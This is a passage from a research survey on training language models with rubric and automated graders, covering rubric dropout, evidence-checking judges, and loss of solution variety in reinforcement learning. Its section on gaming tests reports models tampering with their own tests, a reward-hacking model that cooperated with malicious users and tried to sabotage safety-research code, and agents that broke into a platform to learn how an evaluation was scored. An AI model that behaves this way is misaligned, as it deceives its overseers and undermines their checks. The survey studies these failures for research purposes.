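*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for a model to rely on any one criterion by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. All attempts at the same task are graded on the same remaining criteria so that they can be compared fairly with the group average. A trick that satisfies one criterion then works only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways usually still scores higher.

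The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the models' answers on other benchmarks. With dropout, the stronger judge's scores late in training were up to 3 points higher in medicine and up to 7 points higher in science than without it. The gain varied with the model and the amount of dropout, and was zero in one case.

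Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, well above the 57.4 that the run with dropout averaged late in training. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, if the developer could reliably recognize it.

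Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that point without a panel. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers then measure how likely the same model would be to write them without seeing it. In runs with a weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising around when the panel's scores peaked, and across all four main runs the two peaks were within 100 steps of each other. The method is promising but needs testing with other kinds of rubrics before anyone relies on it.

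Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together. Another fix, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's attempts, did worse than no fix, possibly because it concentrated the rewards on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

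Another approach is to make the judge look for evidence. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) deleted the content required by the criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had originally credited, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In their fix, the judge separately scores whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether its claims are supported. The lowest score determines the credit.

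Accuracy on a set of medical research questions rose by 6 to 20 points compared with ordinary rubric training, but scores on a difficult part of HealthBench rose by only about 3 points. The method also revises the rubric during training and rewards answers that another model can use to answer factual questions, so the overall gains don't show how much the evidence check contributed.

Occasionally using a more reliable grader can help too. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct grader at every tenth step, the arithmetic plateaus turned into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, which would be expensive with a human expert as the grader. The models also kept producing the phrases that the faulty grader rewarded, but now alongside correct work.

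Gupta and Joshi found no single fix shown to work against all of random, exploitable and other patterned errors. Correcting the training signal for known error rates, for example, works for some kinds of noise but failed when the wrong answers in the key came from a model's own mistakes. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the trained model's own work at the start and end of training. A grader that does well at the start may do badly on answers that the model later learns to write for it.

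### When gaming the tests leads to other misconduct

Learning to exploit a grader can also affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about cheating on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where they knew cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat on the tests, it misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and, in 12% of trials, trying to sabotage code for AI safety research.

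Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the gaming from leading to other misconduct, though the model still gamed the tests. This suggests that the other misconduct depended on the model treating the gaming as wrong. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

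Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on how easily gaming can start. Researchers trained eight models on tasks where each model could tamper with its own tests, and two learned to do so. In a related experiment, six models first learned from examples of another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained such tampering. Two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

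METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This does not establish that training caused the behavior.

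## Whether training on a correct grader reduces the variety of solutions

Training with a narrow grader steers a model away from the valid solutions that the grader rejects. Training with an error-free grader, which accepts every valid solution, can also reduce variety, and often makes a model right more often but in fewer different ways. Researchers call this *mode collapse*. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that the term should cover only a loss of variety among correct solutions, since a model that stops giving wrong answers is simply learning.

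### How a small lead grows

Suppose a bug has two equally good fixes, and out of a model's 20 attempts, six use the first fix, four use the second and ten fail. The group-average formula gives every correct attempt an advantage of 1, so the first fix is reinforced six times and the second only four times. Training therefore raises the probability of the first fix more, which makes it appear more often in the next group and gain more again.

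*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and argues that it ends in collapse whenever training maximizes only the average reward. A model that kept both fixes would get the same average reward, so the reward itself doesn't favor collapse.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, apply the argument to correct solutions with a simplified model of training. If we treat all failed attempts as one kind, their equations give these results for the two fixes:

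| Correct attempts | First fix, share of all attempts | Second fix, share of all attempts | Split of correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60/40 |
| 90% | 62% | 28% | 69/31 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 83/17 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 93/7 |

The second fix becomes more common at first because it replaces failures, then becomes less common as the first fix replaces it. If every attempt were correct, all rewards would equal the average and the split between the two fixes would stop changing.

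A solution that has become rare is hard to recover, because the grader can't reward it unless the model produces it. A group of 16 attempts will almost certainly include a solution that the model uses 20% of the time, but only about 15% of such groups will include one that it uses 1% of the time.

The equations leave out a lot, including the penalty for moving away from the original model and how learning one solution changes the probability of others. Experiments are needed to show whether collapse happens in practice, and how fast.

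### Measuring variety separately from accuracy

To measure collapse, someone has to decide when two correct answers are different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, whose checker reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. It has five kinds of task:

| Task | What counts as a different solution |
|---|---|
| Color the points of a network so that connected points differ | A different coloring |
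| Combine given numbers to reach a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of additions and multiplications |
| Write a one-line Python function that returns a divisor of each of several numbers | A different list of divisors |
| Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | A different series of intermediate equations |
| Plan a snack within nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients |

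The benchmark's measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If *qᵢ* is the share of correct answers that use solution *i*, then

variety = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

An even split between two solutions has a variety of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50, and a 95/5 split has a variety of 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. Dividing 1 by (1 − variety) gives the *effective number* of solutions, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.1 for the 95/5 split.

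Accuracy can't show whether variety has fallen, because it is the same however the correct answers are divided among solutions. Counting the different correct solutions can also mislead. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Eight attempts then produce 1.14 different correct solutions on average. If training raises its accuracy to 90% but changes the split to 95/5, eight attempts produce 1.31. The count rises because the model fails less often, even though variety falls from 0.50 to 0.095.

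d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on each kind of task with three training methods. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python task, the model could at first solve 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with one method it could do so for as few as 22.

Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also gave highly concentrated answers, with an average effective number of solutions between 1.17 and 1.47. Most problems had at least four or five valid solutions, and the hardest Python problems in this test had 355 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol tried a sample of those Python problems 512 times each and found an average of only 1.34 solutions per problem.

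These results don't show that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the leading models' solutions, because nobody outside the companies can test the models before and after training. The wording of the task also affects variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a hint about the order of steps from the harder equation problems, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained nearly one more distinct solution on average.

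### Rehearsing every solution equally

d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to save one example of each correct solution that the model finds for a training problem, up to 16 per problem. Training then rehearses the saved examples with equal weight, so a solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times.

Two training methods were tested on three small models, with and without rehearsal. With rehearsal, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct was 13 to 44 percentage points higher, and variety was 0.05 to 0.30 higher. A model can therefore keep several solutions without becoming less accurate.

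It is tempting to conclude that variety *caused* the gain in accuracy, but most of the gain probably has another source. The researchers also tried saving only the first solution to each problem, using the smallest model:

| Training | At least one of eight attempts correct | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 44% | 0.004 |
| Rehearses one solution per problem | 71% | 0.218 |
| Rehearses every solution found | 80% | 0.372 |

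Rehearsing a single success produced about three quarters of the gain in accuracy. In ordinary training, the model learns only from groups that contain both correct and failed attempts, which were just 1.5% of groups in the Python task. Rehearsal gives it something to learn from when a group lacks that mix. Another test compared weighting solutions equally with weighting them by how often the model found each one. Equal weights preserved more solutions but made no detectable difference to accuracy.

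The method also can't preserve a solution that the model never finds. On a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, it helped a lot with three kinds of task and hardly at all with the snack task, though the researchers ran each comparison only once.

### Solutions lost at the first step

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied where in a solution the variety narrows. They used the arithmetic puzzle also used in ModeBench, because a program can list all its solutions. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can calculate 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

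They followed two training runs on three-billion-parameter models. One used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, and the other used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). At each stage, the model made 320 attempts at each test puzzle:

| Run and training step | Correct on one attempt | Puzzles solved within 256 attempts | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
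| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Training at first increased the PPO model's coverage, the share of solutions it found, partly because the model had to learn the answer format. Between steps 50 and 275, the model became much more accurate, but its coverage fell by two thirds. Part of this decline came from puzzles that the model had stopped solving altogether, but coverage also fell from 56% to 29% on the 58 puzzles that it solved at both steps.

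Zhou and Li then measured the probability that the PPO model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in known correct solutions. Between steps 25 and 275, the drop per token was 16 times as large before the first arithmetic operation as after it, which means the model had mostly stopped starting the other solutions.

The later model could still complete solutions that it had stopped producing on its own. When the researchers supplied only an opening such as "4 ×", the model at step 275 completed a valid solution 21.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% at step 50. Another 28 openings had led to solutions at step 50 but never did at step 275 in 320 attempts without a supplied opening. When given one of those openings, the later model succeeded 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier one.

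Some of the lost solutions can be recovered, but prompting the model for a different method raised coverage from 11.1% to only 12.5%. Blending some of the final model's parameters with those from step 50 raised it to 15.2%, with no loss of accuracy. The four-number puzzle is unusually short. In longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li found that the first calculation still mattered most, but the model had more chances to go wrong afterwards.

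### Lost variety on unsolved questions

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that, after training, a model tried fewer different answers to unsolved questions than the original model did with the same number of attempts. The model learns nothing from a question it has never answered correctly, so the loss of variety had apparently spread from solved questions, where training had concentrated its answers on a few solutions. Losing variety is more harmful on unsolved questions because the model still has to find a correct answer to them.

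As a result, the model solved new training questions quickly at first but eventually solved fewer in total than the original model did with the same number of attempts. To counter this, Song and colleagues gave the model a bonus for answers it had rarely tried. A simple bonus helped the model solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve its test results. Versions that also penalized overused answers did better.

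*All Roads Lead to Rome* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that reason about images. The trained models were more accurate on one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when allowed up to four attempts. Most of the variety disappeared within the first 20 training steps.

More attempts don't always favor the original model. Zhou and Li also tested a seven-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks. Training raised its accuracy on one attempt from 37.9% to 51.0%, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts stayed at about 75%. The trained model was more reliable and could solve about as many problems as before.

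The order of training may also matter. OLMo-3, an open model, was trained first on worked examples, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the six benchmarks from 50.8% to 61.3% and reduced the variety of its first calculations only slightly. OLMo-3 differs from the other models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training order kept the reduction small.

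Zhou and Li have more direct evidence that examples can teach variety. They trained models on the arithmetic puzzle with one, two, four or eight solutions per problem. The model trained on one solution per problem found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new puzzles, and the model trained on eight found 76.6%. Someone has to supply these solutions, which is easy for a puzzle but not for a legal brief. Training on examples also doesn't guarantee the right amount of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more varied than the people they are supposed to imitate.

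### Familiar writing

In writing, graders can add to the problem by preferring one good answer to another for the wrong reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the raters had considered the more typical answer more helpful. As a measure of typicality, they used the probability that a model without later training assigned to the text. They then fitted

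rating = true quality + α × log(probability of the text)

and got an α of 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with another. A positive α means that more typical answers got higher ratings. The pairs matched only on correctness, though, and a familiar answer may really be easier to understand, so some of this preference may be legitimate.

Training on such ratings can turn a mild preference into a strong one. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, then among equally good answers

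new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a 60/40 split between two equally good stories becomes 69/31. If α is four times β, the split becomes 88/12. Familiarity breaks ties, so it has the most influence when many answers are equally good, which is common in fiction.

One sign of reduced variety is that AI-written stories often reuse the same character names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions Elara in stories by Google's Gemma models and Elias in those by other models. Using an AI judge instead of human raters may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favor text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

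Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests. The tests used models from 2025 and earlier.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward instead. Their method, called DARLING, has a model answer each request several times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The reward is

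quality × share of the other answers that are different

Suppose two of four jokes about programming use the same pun. Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3, while the other two jokes keep their full scores. Because the scores are multiplied, an original but terrible joke still scores very low. However, an original joke with a quality of 0.7 would score higher than a repeated joke with a quality of 0.8, which is undesirable if the user wants only one joke.

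| Llama model and training | Different answers per request | Win rate for quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters, original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Ordinary training | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING did better than ordinary training on both measures. GPT-4o judged the quality, so the second column reflects the biases of an AI judge, but it is encouraging that the more varied models kept all of the improvement.

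### When variety matters

Someone who asks for a bug fix usually needs only one that works, so a narrower range of solutions may be worth accepting for higher accuracy. In Zhou and Li's experiment, the PPO model was more than five times as accurate on a single attempt at step 275 as at step 50. Consistency is also useful. Code is easier to maintain if similar problems have similar fixes, and a company's help desk should give every customer the same answer about refunds.

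Valid solutions also aren't always equally good. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that an alternative may pass every check and still be risky or costly. Their measure counts a model as less varied if it usually picks the better of two solutions, even though most users would want it to. A high variety score is therefore not a goal in itself.

Variety matters more in *search*, where a system makes many attempts and a checker picks out one that works. With 256 attempts per puzzle, the PPO model from step 50 solved 59.6% of the puzzles, while the more accurate model from step 275 solved only 38.5%. Which model is better depends on how many attempts the user can run and whether a program can check them. Combining models also helps in search. For every pair of models tested in ModeBench, four answers from each model contained more distinct solutions than eight answers from one of them did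 on average.

Alternatives are also useful if circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers to each problem, then withdrew an option, such as a snack ingredient. With rehearsal, the chance that at least one answer still worked was 6 to 20 percentage points higher in the snack, coloring and Python tasks, but almost unchanged for the equations.

In brainstorming, a second idea is worth little if it repeats the first. A person can see repetition in a list of ten suggestions, but it is much harder to notice when many users each receive one answer. Li and colleagues asked the larger Llama model four times which online shop to try first for a leather wallet, and it replied "Amazon" every time. After training with DARLING, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

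Amazon is a reasonable suggestion for any one shopper, but if millions of people ask, the same reply sends them all to the same shop. As with the river metaphors in *Artificial Hivemind*, a developer can't see this problem in any single answer. They have to compare many answers to the same request, and report how much the answers vary separately from how often they are correct.
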